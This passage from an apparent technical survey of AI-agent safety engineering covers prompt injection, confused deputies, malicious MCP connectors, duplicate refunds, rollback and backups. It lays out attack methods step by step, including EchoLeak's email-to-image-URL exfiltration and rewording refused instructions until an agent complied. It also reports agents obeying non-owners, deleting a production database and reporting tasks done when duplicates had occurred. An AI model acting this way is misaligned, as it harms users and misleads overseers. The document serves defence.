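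The argument is sound for PocketOS, but there is little evidence for the wider method. Salomon and colleagues work for Bluebear Security, and their example relies on confidential records. They don't measure how common these gaps are or whether recording them prevents losses. The fourth condition also depends on someone deciding which checks an agent requires. A strict team could open a record for nearly every coding agent in the company, and its staff might then treat a thousand open records much as developers treat a thousand approval requests. Ranking the gaps by the worst loss each one allows would help, though the paper provides no numerical score.

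The shop's payment key would be near the top of such a ranking. The record would list the key, the employee responsible for it and its permission to issue refunds of any size. An engineer would move the key into the refund service, then use the assistant's access to request a €5,000 refund in the payment company's test system. The engineer would close the record only if the service refused the request.

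## Harmful instructions and components from outside the system

The refund service would reject a €5,000 refund even if a stranger had caused the model to request it. Strangers can influence the model's requests because the data it receives through a connection can contain instructions.

Suppose the shop connects its assistant to the customer-service inbox. A customer writes about a broken toaster and adds a line telling the assistant to include the delivery addresses of the last ten orders in its reply. The model receives the shop's instructions and the email as one stream of text, with markers showing where the email starts and ends. Developers train models to give the shop's instructions priority, which makes the model likely to ignore the added line, but the prompt injection succeeds if the model obeys it.

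Databases once had a problem similar to prompt injection: they could mistake data, such as a customer's name, for part of a command. A program can now send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that checking the format of the input doesn't reliably stop prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

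### The confused deputy

The shop assistant can read every order, but the customer is allowed to see only her own. If she gets the assistant to show her other customers' orders, it becomes a confused deputy, Hardy's term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

Hardy's example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. One user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

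The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, which he could do only if he had one himself.

The shop's refund permit works in much the same way. For lookups, the harness can give the assistant access only to the orders of the customer it is answering. If the model then follows the line about ten addresses, the lookup fails. The shop still has to confirm who the customer is, and an email's sender address is easy to forge.

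### Agents that obeyed people who did not own them

In February 2026 twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven case studies of what went wrong. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Each had an owner, an email account, a command line and access to the chat service Discord.

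- **Private emails.** A researcher who didn't own the agent Ash said he urgently needed a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, and then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him.
- **A social security number.** The agent Jarvis refused to give out the number by itself, but disclosed it when a researcher requested the whole email.
- **A false name.** A researcher changed her or his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed in the original channel, where the account's ID had stayed the same. In a new private channel, it accepted the name and deleted its own memory and settings files.
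- **An editable rulebook.** Ash saved a link to a set of rules that a researcher could still edit. He later added harmful instructions, and Ash refused about half the time. He reworded the refused instructions until Ash complied with all of them.

The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 variations of a request that used fake system tags and similar tricks. But the rulebook case shows why a high refusal rate gives limited protection, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and try again.

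These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to them. Some of the failures are therefore easy to prevent. To guard against the false name, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions. It would be safer for the harness to compare the IDs before it allows a deletion.

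### EchoLeak and the way out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw that let an outsider extract this data by sending an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how it worked:

1. The outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions.
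2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and its search retrieves the email along with internal material.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential text into a web address in its answer.
4. The employee's browser contacts that address automatically to load an image, which delivers the text to the outsider.

Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed the email, which read like a normal request to a colleague. Filters on outgoing links also failed.

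Copilot had to read email to work as intended. The flaw became dangerous because the same session could also read the employee's other files, and the answer could make the browser contact an outside server. Without that outside connection, the model might still have written a strange answer, but only the employee would have seen it.

Nobody is known to have lost data through EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and said that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a real-world exploit, while Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, classify it as demonstrated because no harm to customers is documented. The registry's classification fits the evidence better. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according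 to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that arose when a user connected ChatGPT's Deep Research to Gmail. The outgoing request came from the research agent's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have found no trace of it. The provider fixed this flaw in August 2025, and again no victims are publicly known.

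### Connectors that change after approval

A malicious connector can cause harm without misleading the model. In September 2025, somebody published `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server for sending email, on npm, a public site for sharing code. The package had no connection to Postmark, the email company whose name it used. Postmark says the publisher built trust over 15 versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied every email to an outside server.

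The package gained that trust quickly. Snyk, a security company, dates the package's first version to 15 September and version 1.0.18 to 17 September. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports 1,500 downloads a week, though a download doesn't prove that anyone sent email through the package.

The connector could steal emails because it handled their full text and could add recipients. If the shop had installed it, a harness rule limiting emails to the address on the order would not have stopped this, because the connector added the hidden copy after the harness checked the recipient. The email provider would have had to enforce the rule.

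Honest updates can also give an agent more power than its user approved. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on a computer. The old version accepted a command and a time limit. The new one also let the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. A safety rule written for one shell may not work for another. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool starts accepting more kinds of input, though they could not determine this for two.

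Remote tools can change without any update on the user's side. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that 40.6% of MCP servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same name. In 4.2% of cases the server had moved to a different host, and the registry had no way to notify people who had already installed it.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

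Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave Drift access to customers' other systems, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen tokens to copy data from these systems. The attacker did not need prompt injection, because a valid token works for anyone who holds it.

The security firm Mandiant found that the attacker had been in Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. Google knew of at least 700 victims. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into either system.

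*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts from Salesforce took place between 8 and 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The attacker had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues believe the attacker mainly wanted to find more passwords and keys in the stolen data.

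One victim, Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. The attacker first logged in on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August, the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted secrets into some of the cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the text. It replaced all the tokens and found no sign of misuse.

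Cloudflare used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact the company. The chatbot may have needed to open support cases, and perhaps to look up a few, but it is hard to see why it needed to export them all. That permission let an attacker with a stolen token take the whole archive. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside integrations the least access they need, limiting which network addresses can use a token, and watching for unusually large exports. An address restriction could have stopped this attacker, who logged in from rented servers.

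### Keeping untrusted text away from powerful tools

Prompt injection is still a practical way to attack language-model systems. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that, in a year of test attacks on agents, instructions in outside content were the most reliable way to gain initial access. The testers also often got past human approval, for example through approval fatigue.

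In a post on EchoLeak, Willison (2025) warns against combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". If a system lacks any one of the three, an injected instruction cannot leak private data in this way, even if the model obeys it.

The shop could separate them by running the model twice. The first run has no tools. It reads the email and fills in a form with an order number, a reason from a fixed list and the action the customer wants. The second run has the tools and receives only the form. The customer can still lie about the toaster, but her line about ten addresses won't reach the second run unless the form includes a free-text field.

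With this separation, the system completes fewer tasks. If the shop gets 200 emails a day and one in ten doesn't fit the form, employees have to answer 20 of them, which takes 80 minutes at four minutes each. The same trade-off applies to Copilot. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work, so it may miss relevant information.

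Tracking where data came from is more flexible. The harness labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels before a tool call. It could let the assistant send an email to an address from the order database, but hold an email to an address that appeared only in a customer's message. In the EchoLeak case, such a rule would have blocked an answer that combined internal text with a web address from an outsider's email.

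The labels are hard to maintain once the model has mixed its sources. If it summarises ten internal documents and one outside email, any sentence in the summary may depend on the email. To be safe, the harness has to treat the whole summary as untrusted, and it will then block or hold many harmless actions. Rajani, Garg and Rezk connect this approach to Hardy's problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, which relates protection against confused deputies to rules on how untrusted data may influence a program.

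A deployer should measure both how many attacks a defence stops and how much ordinary work it prevents. The AgentDojo test suite allows both measurements. According to Kumar and colleagues, it has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, and it checks what the agent actually changed.

### Approving a fixed version of each tool

A deployer can pin a connector to the version it approved and block other versions until someone reviews them. Pinning would have kept a company that had approved an early version of `postmark-mcp` from automatically receiving the malicious one.

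Ameur and colleagues measured how many reviews different rules would require. They compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers, covering 565 updates. The counts below leave out newly added tools, which need approval under every rule.

| When a person must approve the tool again | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Its description or input schema changes | 2,004 |
| Its input schema changes | 1,197 |
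| It may accept input that it did not accept before | 645 |
| The change breaks calls that used to work | 617 |

The last rule needs the fewest approvals, but it misses the Desktop Commander update, because all the old calls still worked. It also misses 411 other changes that let a tool accept more. The rule that Ameur and colleagues propose, in the third row, catches these changes with only 28 more approvals than the last rule.

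Many of those approvals would still be for harmless additions, such as a limit on the number of results. Ameur and colleagues judged that at least 76 of the 412 changes involved an argument that affects something important, such as where data goes. Most of the clearest cases came from two servers, so the numbers could be quite different for another set of tools.

None of these rules detects a change in a tool's behavior if its description and schema stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore records a trusted tool's answers to a set of test inputs and later compares new answers with them. In an experiment with secretly altered tools, this reduced the number of tasks affected by corrupted results from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent completed as many tasks as before, but the completion score had not reflected the corruption even without the checks. Each check also requires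 extra tool calls.

Chen and colleagues also pinned the versions of 59 real tools and tested them over eleven weeks. The answers from seven of the tools still changed, which can happen when a pinned connector gets its data from an outside service.

Even this kind of test would probably have missed the altered `postmark-mcp`, because a connector can send a hidden copy and still return its usual reply. To find the copy, the shop would have to send a test email and check the provider's record of who received it.

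## Repeated, half-finished and irreversible actions

Even with a reviewed connector and a narrow permit, the shop can refund the same kettle twice. If the payment company receives the refund request but its confirmation gets lost, the harness reports a timeout. The timeout doesn't show whether the money has moved, so if the model retries, it may issue a second refund.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call a tool atomic if its reply always shows correctly what the call changed. They describe four ways in which real tools fall short of this:

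| Failure | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Timeout after the action took effect | The payment company issues the refund, but the harness stops waiting before the confirmation arrives |
| Delayed view of the new state | The refund is complete, but the list of refunds comes from a database copy that doesn't include it yet |
| Partial success | The tool should return the money and close the return case, but it only returns the money |
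| Conflict with another writer | An employee edits the order while the assistant is working on it, and the database rejects the assistant's update |

In the first two cases, an agent that repeats the call pays twice. In the third, it should complete only the missing half, and in the fourth, it should read the order again before trying anything.

The researchers built a wrapper, a layer of code between the agent and its tools. After an unclear reply, the wrapper checks whether the intended result already exists and repeats the call only if it doesn't. They tested it in a simulated company with one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The highest of three fault levels had a 35% chance of a timeout and a 25% chance of a delayed view. They ran each combination of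 task, fault level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

| Task | Faults | Runs with duplicates, no wrapper | With wrapper | Task success, no wrapper | With wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
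| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

The paper reports a significant drop in duplicates in every setting, but the p-values for the customer task at low and medium fault levels (0.0502 and 0.0622) are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. A bigger limitation is that the agent without the wrapper was told to retry without checking. The experiment therefore measures how much harm such retries do, but gives little evidence of how often agents make them.

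A separate run on the customer task compared three methods. Agents that retried without checking succeeded about 58% of the time, those that checked but never retried about 80%, and those that checked and then retried about 72%. The gap between the last two may well be due to chance, and most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

### Fifty-three extra refunds

Suppose a customer buys a kettle for €38 and a toaster for €55 in one order, then returns the kettle. The payment company carries out every refund request it receives, but each confirmation gets lost with probability *q*. The agent repeats the request until a confirmation arrives.

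The first refund always happens. A second happens if the first confirmation is lost, which has probability *q*, and a third if the first two are lost, which has probability *q*². The expected number of refunds is therefore

1 + q + q² + q³ + … = 1 / (1 − q)

At *q* = 0.05 this is about 1.053, so a thousand refund requests cause about 53 extra refunds, which cost the shop €2,000. Allowing only one retry barely helps, because the first retry accounts for 50 of the 53.

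Payment companies cap the total refund. Stripe allows several refunds against one charge, but never more in total than the customer paid (*Refund and cancel payments*). On this €93 order, a second €38 refund goes through and a third fails. If the order had been only the kettle, the second would have failed too. Wix warns online merchants about this difference between full and partial refunds in *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*.

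The single-use permit from the shop's refund service would also block a second request, unless the harness can get a new permit. Even if the permit blocks that request, the shop still won't know whether the customer got her money.

### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if it has the same effect whether it is carried out once or several times. Setting a delivery address to "12 Mill Lane" is idempotent, and paying out €38 is not. An idempotency key makes the payment safe to repeat:

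1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as `refund-return-2203`, and stores it.
2. The payment company issues the refund and saves its reply together with the key.
3. The reply gets lost, so the harness sends the same request with the same key.
4. The payment company recognises the key and returns the saved reply without paying again.

The harness still sends 1.053 requests per refund on average, but the customer gets exactly one payment.

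Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the limits of this protection in Stripe's own service. Stripe rejects a repeated request that has the same key but a different amount. Under the first version of its API, Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, and a request that reuses a deleted key can start a new payment. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises merchants to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request. It also warns that a "500" server error leaves the outcome unknown. Stripe saves that error and returns it again for the same key, so somebody has to look up the refund itself to find out whether it went through.

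The key has to identify the intended refund, so every attempt at that refund must use the same key. In the simulated payments of *FinalityBench* (2026), programs that reused the original key never charged anyone twice, while programs that created a new key charged people twice whenever the original payment also went through.

A key can also be too broad. Suppose the shop builds it from the order number and the amount, and a customer returns two identical kettles from the same order a few hours apart. The payment company treats the second refund as a repeat, resends the first confirmation and pays nothing. A key based on the return number avoids both problems. The wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested builds its keys partly from the time interval in which a call is made, so a retry just after the interval ends could get a new key.

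An agent may also repeat a call without any network fault, because the earlier result has dropped out of its context window (*Agent-First Tool API*, 2026). A stored key works here too, as long as the harness looks it up by return number and doesn't depend on the model to keep it in context.

### When checking first is not enough

If the payment company doesn't accept keys, the agent can look for the refund before it retries. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works on six simulated services with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It recorded every completed action in 25,930 runs.

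When a confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in transit at the timeout and took effect 90 seconds later, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered one request twice, the duplication rate was 74%, because the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

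Even a careful model cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once when a request may be delayed. Suppose a refund request times out at 12:00, and at 12:01 the agent finds no refund. The request may have been lost, or it may be waiting in a queue. *RetryBench* (2026) adds that the refund may already be complete but not yet visible. If the request was lost, an agent that always finishes its task must eventually send another. It sees the same evidence if the request is still queued, so it sends another then too, and the customer gets two refunds.

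An agent can avoid this by waiting, if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, harnesses that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of runs, compared with 93% for those using keys. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour worked in only 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per task, while using keys worked in 94% and took a minute and a half.

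Letting models look up past actions can lead to more duplicates. When a service offered no lookup, the strongest models usually asked a human, and they duplicated 13% of the affected actions. With a lookup available, they duplicated 28 to 31% of the actions that had no protection against repeats, because they checked too early and trusted the result.

Li then changed the simulated services so that every risky operation accepted a key. With no other change, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across four models. In the delayed cases, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or altered the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". The harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and overwriting whatever the model supplies.

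Without idempotency keys, a harness that retries automatically makes things worse, because it repeats the request before the model can check whether the first one went through. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

The shop will rarely learn about a duplicate from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with duplicates. Each task ended with a request to do everything exactly once. Removing that request raised the rate of duplicates from 12% to 22% in cases where a check could have prevented them.

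*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) found large differences between models on a similar problem, in which an app returned a server error that did not show whether the agent's action had gone through. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.2% of the tasks with this fault, almost the same as without it, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 83.1% to 64.4%. Among the runs in which an agent handled the error badly, 41% produced a duplicate, and in 51% the app prevented one by refusing the repeated request.

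### What can be erased, offset or neither

Some mistakes leave no trace after a repair, and others leave a loss that nobody can remove.

| Class | Example | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be erased | An edit to a file with a saved earlier version | Restore the earlier version | Nothing, if nobody used the edited file in the meantime |
| Can be offset | A mistaken charge of €93 | Refund €93 | Two entries on the statement, days without the money, perhaps a fee |
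| Neither | An email that reveals a password | Change the password | The recipient has read the email and may already have used the password |

How far an action can be undone depends on the receiving system as well as the action. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in ordinary language, points out that some services allow an undo only within a time limit. A cloud provider may let a customer delete a server ordered by mistake but still charge for it. A leaked home address is worse than a leaked password because the customer can't replace her address.

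A deployer should sort the tools into these classes before an agent uses them, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes. The paper also calls for explicit authorisation of any action that nobody can offset. Leaving the judgement to the model would be risky. After an unclear error, Li's agents repeated irreversible actions such as emails without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference may be due to chance, but these agents showed no sign of taking more care when an action was irreversible.

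### Transactions, snapshots and delayed deletion

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, when a shop closes the return of a kettle, it marks the case as finished and adds one kettle to the stock. If the second change fails, the database cancels the first, and other users never see the half-finished state. An ordinary transaction covers only one database, so if the same program also sends an email, the database cannot cancel the email.

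The shop can at least keep the case and the refund consistent. The transaction that closes the case also saves a note that a €38 refund is due. A separate program reads these notes and sends each refund with its own idempotency key. If the transaction fails, the note isn't saved and no refund goes out. Engineers call the list of notes an outbox.

A snapshot is a saved copy of a whole system at one moment. Restoring a snapshot is a form of rollback, and it erases every change made since, including good ones. If an agent damages a shop's order database at 3 p.m. and the shop restores the snapshot from noon, the shop also loses three hours of genuine orders.

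With delayed deletion, the system hides a record at once but erases it only after a set time, such as the 48 hours that Railway now allows. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but it uses some storage. The agent must not be able to shorten the delay or erase hidden records early. Delayed deletion doesn't help if the agent overwrites data instead of deleting it.

### An order that fails at the third step

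While a long transaction is open, the database may block other users from the same records. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a chain of short ones, which they called a saga. Either the whole chain finishes, or the system runs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset the completed steps, such as a refund for a charge.

An order for the kettle and the toaster could work like this:

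| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve both items in the warehouse | Release them |
| 2 | Charge the customer €93 | Refund €93 |
| 3 | Book the carrier | Cancel the booking |

The carrier rejects the booking because it doesn't deliver to the customer's island. The harness reads its log, finds that steps 1 and 2 are complete, and undoes them in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. It refunds the €93 and then releases the items.

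The result is close to the starting point but not identical. The customer has seen €93 leave her account. Because each step took effect separately, another shopper may have seen the last kettle marked as sold out and bought one elsewhere, and no compensating action can recover that sale.

Compensation can also fail:

- The refund may time out, which raises the same question as any other lost confirmation. It needs its own key, and an employee has to take over if the retries run out.
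- The charge may have timed out in step 2 and gone through later. If the log lists it as failed, the harness skips the refund. The log needs a third status, "unknown", which the harness has to resolve first.
- The carrier's rejection may really have been a timeout. If the harness cancels a booking that doesn't exist yet, the booking can still appear afterwards, and a driver comes for a parcel nobody packed.
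- The harness may crash halfway through. If its log was only in memory, nobody knows which steps to offset.

A better order of steps avoids some of this. Before charging the customer, the shop can check that the carrier serves the address. It can also place a hold on the €93 and collect the money only after step 3, since releasing a hold is simpler than refunding a charge. The confirmation email should come last because no later step can undo it.

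### YoloFS and the hidden side effects

An agent may run a command without knowing which files it will change. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to make these changes visible and reversible. YoloFS is a filesystem (the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files) that sits between the agent and the user's real files.

YoloFS keeps every change in a separate staging area. The agent sees its edits as if they were real, but the original files don't change until the user commits the edits, which the agent cannot do itself. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to the previous snapshot.

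To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage. In one, a program for tidying code rewrote two source files and deleted two pages of documentation. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given no extra instructions to look for damage. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage on its own in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user about the other.

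In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes but treated them as normal. One script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent accepted as an ordinary part of deployment. The user could still reject the changes because YoloFS had not yet applied them. But the user would have to notice the problem, and someone reviewing hundreds of changed files at the end of a session may become as careless as someone approving hundreds of commands.

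A second test measured how much YoloFS interferes with routine work. On 112 tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's attention 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Without YoloFS, OpenAI's Codex completed every task and also needed attention 0.4 times per task. The routine tasks were single operations, and the 11 damaging tasks used projects of at most 41 lines, so neither test shows how well people review the changes from a long session.

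YoloFS controls only files. It cannot hold back an email to a customer or the deletion of a remote database, like the one the agent at PocketOS deleted. Snapshots don't help either once an agent has read a secret.

### Undo for remote services

Remote services need a different approach, because the agent's computer has no earlier copy of their data to restore. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: restoring the agent's own memory, offsetting the steps of a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world. The survey finds that the third kind is the rarest, although it matters most.

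Restoring only the agent's memory can cause new harm. If the shop returns its assistant to a state saved before a refund, the assistant has no record of the refund and may issue it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, cites a study of five agent frameworks in which such a restoration led to a double payment. The restored state has to include a list of the actions that have already taken effect outside the system.

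Several recent designs keep such a list. *NaSh* suggests that each service return instructions for undoing a call and a deadline for doing so. If a call triggers others, the earliest deadline applies to the whole chain. Planarian, which the same review describes, combines snapshots of local data with recorded compensating actions for remote changes. STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services, has an undo agent that works back through a stack of completed actions, according to *POLAR* (2026).

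Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, tested a similar method. Their software logs every tool call. When a call fails, the software retries it if the error looks temporary, then looks for another tool, and finally offsets the effects of all the completed steps. A tool's MCP description can name the tool that reverses it, as `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`. If the description doesn't name one, a language model has to find it.

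In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed. The agent was then supposed to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even with instructions on how to recover. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans its steps in advance, succeeded in one. With the stronger GPT-5.4, no system succeeded in any run. Three runs are too few to rank the systems or the models, but they show that these systems could not yet reliably cancel the two flights.

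A system can also compensate too much. In another test, where the task had become impossible, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before it stopped. If each one had been a real cancellation or refund, the recovery would have done more damage than the original failure.

RAC also treats a tool as having no lasting effects if it can't find a way to reverse them. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every harmless command that has no opposite, such as printing text, would stop normal work. But the assumption is wrong for an email tool. The shop could instead require a compensating action, or a note that none exists, for every tool that writes. The harness could then ask a person before using a tool that has no compensating action.

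None of these designs can undo the leak of a secret, and all of them depend on the remote service to accept the reversal. Reversing an action is harder when several agents work at once. If one agent reserves the last kettle and a second agent sells it, undoing the reservation also affects the customer who bought the kettle.

### Backups that the agent cannot delete

When nothing else can reverse the damage, the shop needs a backup. A backup protects against an accident only if the accident can't destroy it too. Suppose the database and its backup each have a 1% chance of being lost in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. But if one credential can delete both, an agent that misuses it could destroy them together, and the chance of losing both may be close to 1%.

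PocketOS had this problem with the backups it managed itself, and programmers can have it on their own computers. Git keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder. The history also omits files the user has told Git to ignore, which often include large files and secrets.

The shop should therefore keep its backups in a separate account, with a credential that the assistant's harness and the main database server never receive. The program that makes the backups needs permission to add new copies but not to delete old ones. Some storage services can also block all deletions for a fixed period, even by an administrator.

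That period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice damage. Among the reports Zhong and colleagues collected that included this information, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed it later, and the rest never noticed it. If the shop keeps seven daily copies and discovers after ten days that an agent has been overwriting addresses, every copy contains wrong addresses.

A message that a backup succeeded is weak evidence that anyone can restore it. The file may be empty, the decryption key may have been lost with the server, or the restored database may not work with the current software. Daily test restores like those at DataTalks.Club would expose such faults.

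The shop can rehearse a restore on a separate server. An employee restores last night's backup using only the credentials that would survive a real deletion, times the restore, and compares the number of orders with the number in the live system. She then opens a few recent orders to check that their contents are right.

The rehearsal should also cover the hours since the backup. A database restored from last night's copy contains none of today's refunds, so the assistant would see returned kettles but no record of repayment. The assistant has to stay switched off until the shop has copied the missing refunds from the payment company's records. The idempotency keys would block some repeat refunds, but only if the payment company still has the keys and the harness reuses them.

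## How incidents are classified and counted

Two public databases of AI failures include the PocketOS deletion, but only one shows that the company got its data back. Neither has a label for the token that made the deletion possible.

Databases differ partly because they sort incidents by different things:

| Sorted by | Question | Answer for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why did it go wrong? | A token for web domains could also delete storage |
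| Mechanism | How did the failure unfold? | The agent found the token in a file and sent a request to Railway |
| Event | What did the system do that it should not have done? | It deleted the live database |
| Harm | Who lost what? | Rental firms couldn't see their bookings |
| Whether harm occurred | Did anyone suffer a real loss? | Yes |

In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) think a database can usefully apply several classification schemes at once, since each helps answer a different question. They are more concerned about conflicting definitions of an incident, because legal duties can depend on them. Schemes can also become outdated. One that sorts incidents by technology and predates today's language models would put most new incidents under "other".

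### PocketOS under five schemes

The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event into one numbered incident, and it accepts near misses as well as harm. It hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by harm and separates tangible from intangible losses. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Two from MIT cover the general cause and the type of risk. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database.

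The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects news articles. Its software labels an event an incident if harm occurred and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow, and writes the reasons for each label.

Microsoft published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025 and added seven categories in June 2026. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues described in September 2026, uses its own labels, and it links records to the OWASP list where that list applies.

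The AI Incident Database and the OECD assigned the labels in their rows below. The labels in the other rows come from applying each scheme's published rules to the known facts.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Label for PocketOS | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT taxonomies, in the AI Incident Database | General cause and type of risk | Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment, "lack of capability or robustness" | The token and Railway's part |
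| OECD monitor | Harm | Incident, with economic and reputational harm | The token and the recovery |
| Microsoft's seven new categories | Mechanism, usually an attack | None fits | The whole event |
| OWASP list | Mechanism | Identity and privilege abuse, rogue agent | Whether anyone suffered harm |
| Agent Incident Registry | How the event became public, who acted, whether harm occurred | Safety failure, agent acted, harm realised | The size of the loss |

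The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* has only the MIT labels, which software assigned. The label "Lack of capability or robustness" would fit almost any accident in which an agent makes a bad decision. The written description mentions the broad token and the recovery, but an engineer filtering by label could not find other incidents involving broad tokens. The page's automatic list of similar incidents doesn't help either, as it includes a security robot that fell into a fountain in 2017.

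The OECD monitor's record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". It lists real estate among the affected industries, probably because the monitor's software misclassified the word "rental". A researcher who used this record to count permanent data losses would include one that Railway later reversed.

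Microsoft based its revision on a year of test attacks, and nearly all of the seven new categories assume an attacker. They include malicious plugins, instructions hidden in images, and agents that lie to other agents about their permissions. The categories are useful for planning further test attacks, but a team that tested only for them would not check what its agent does when it finds a powerful access token in a file during an ordinary task.

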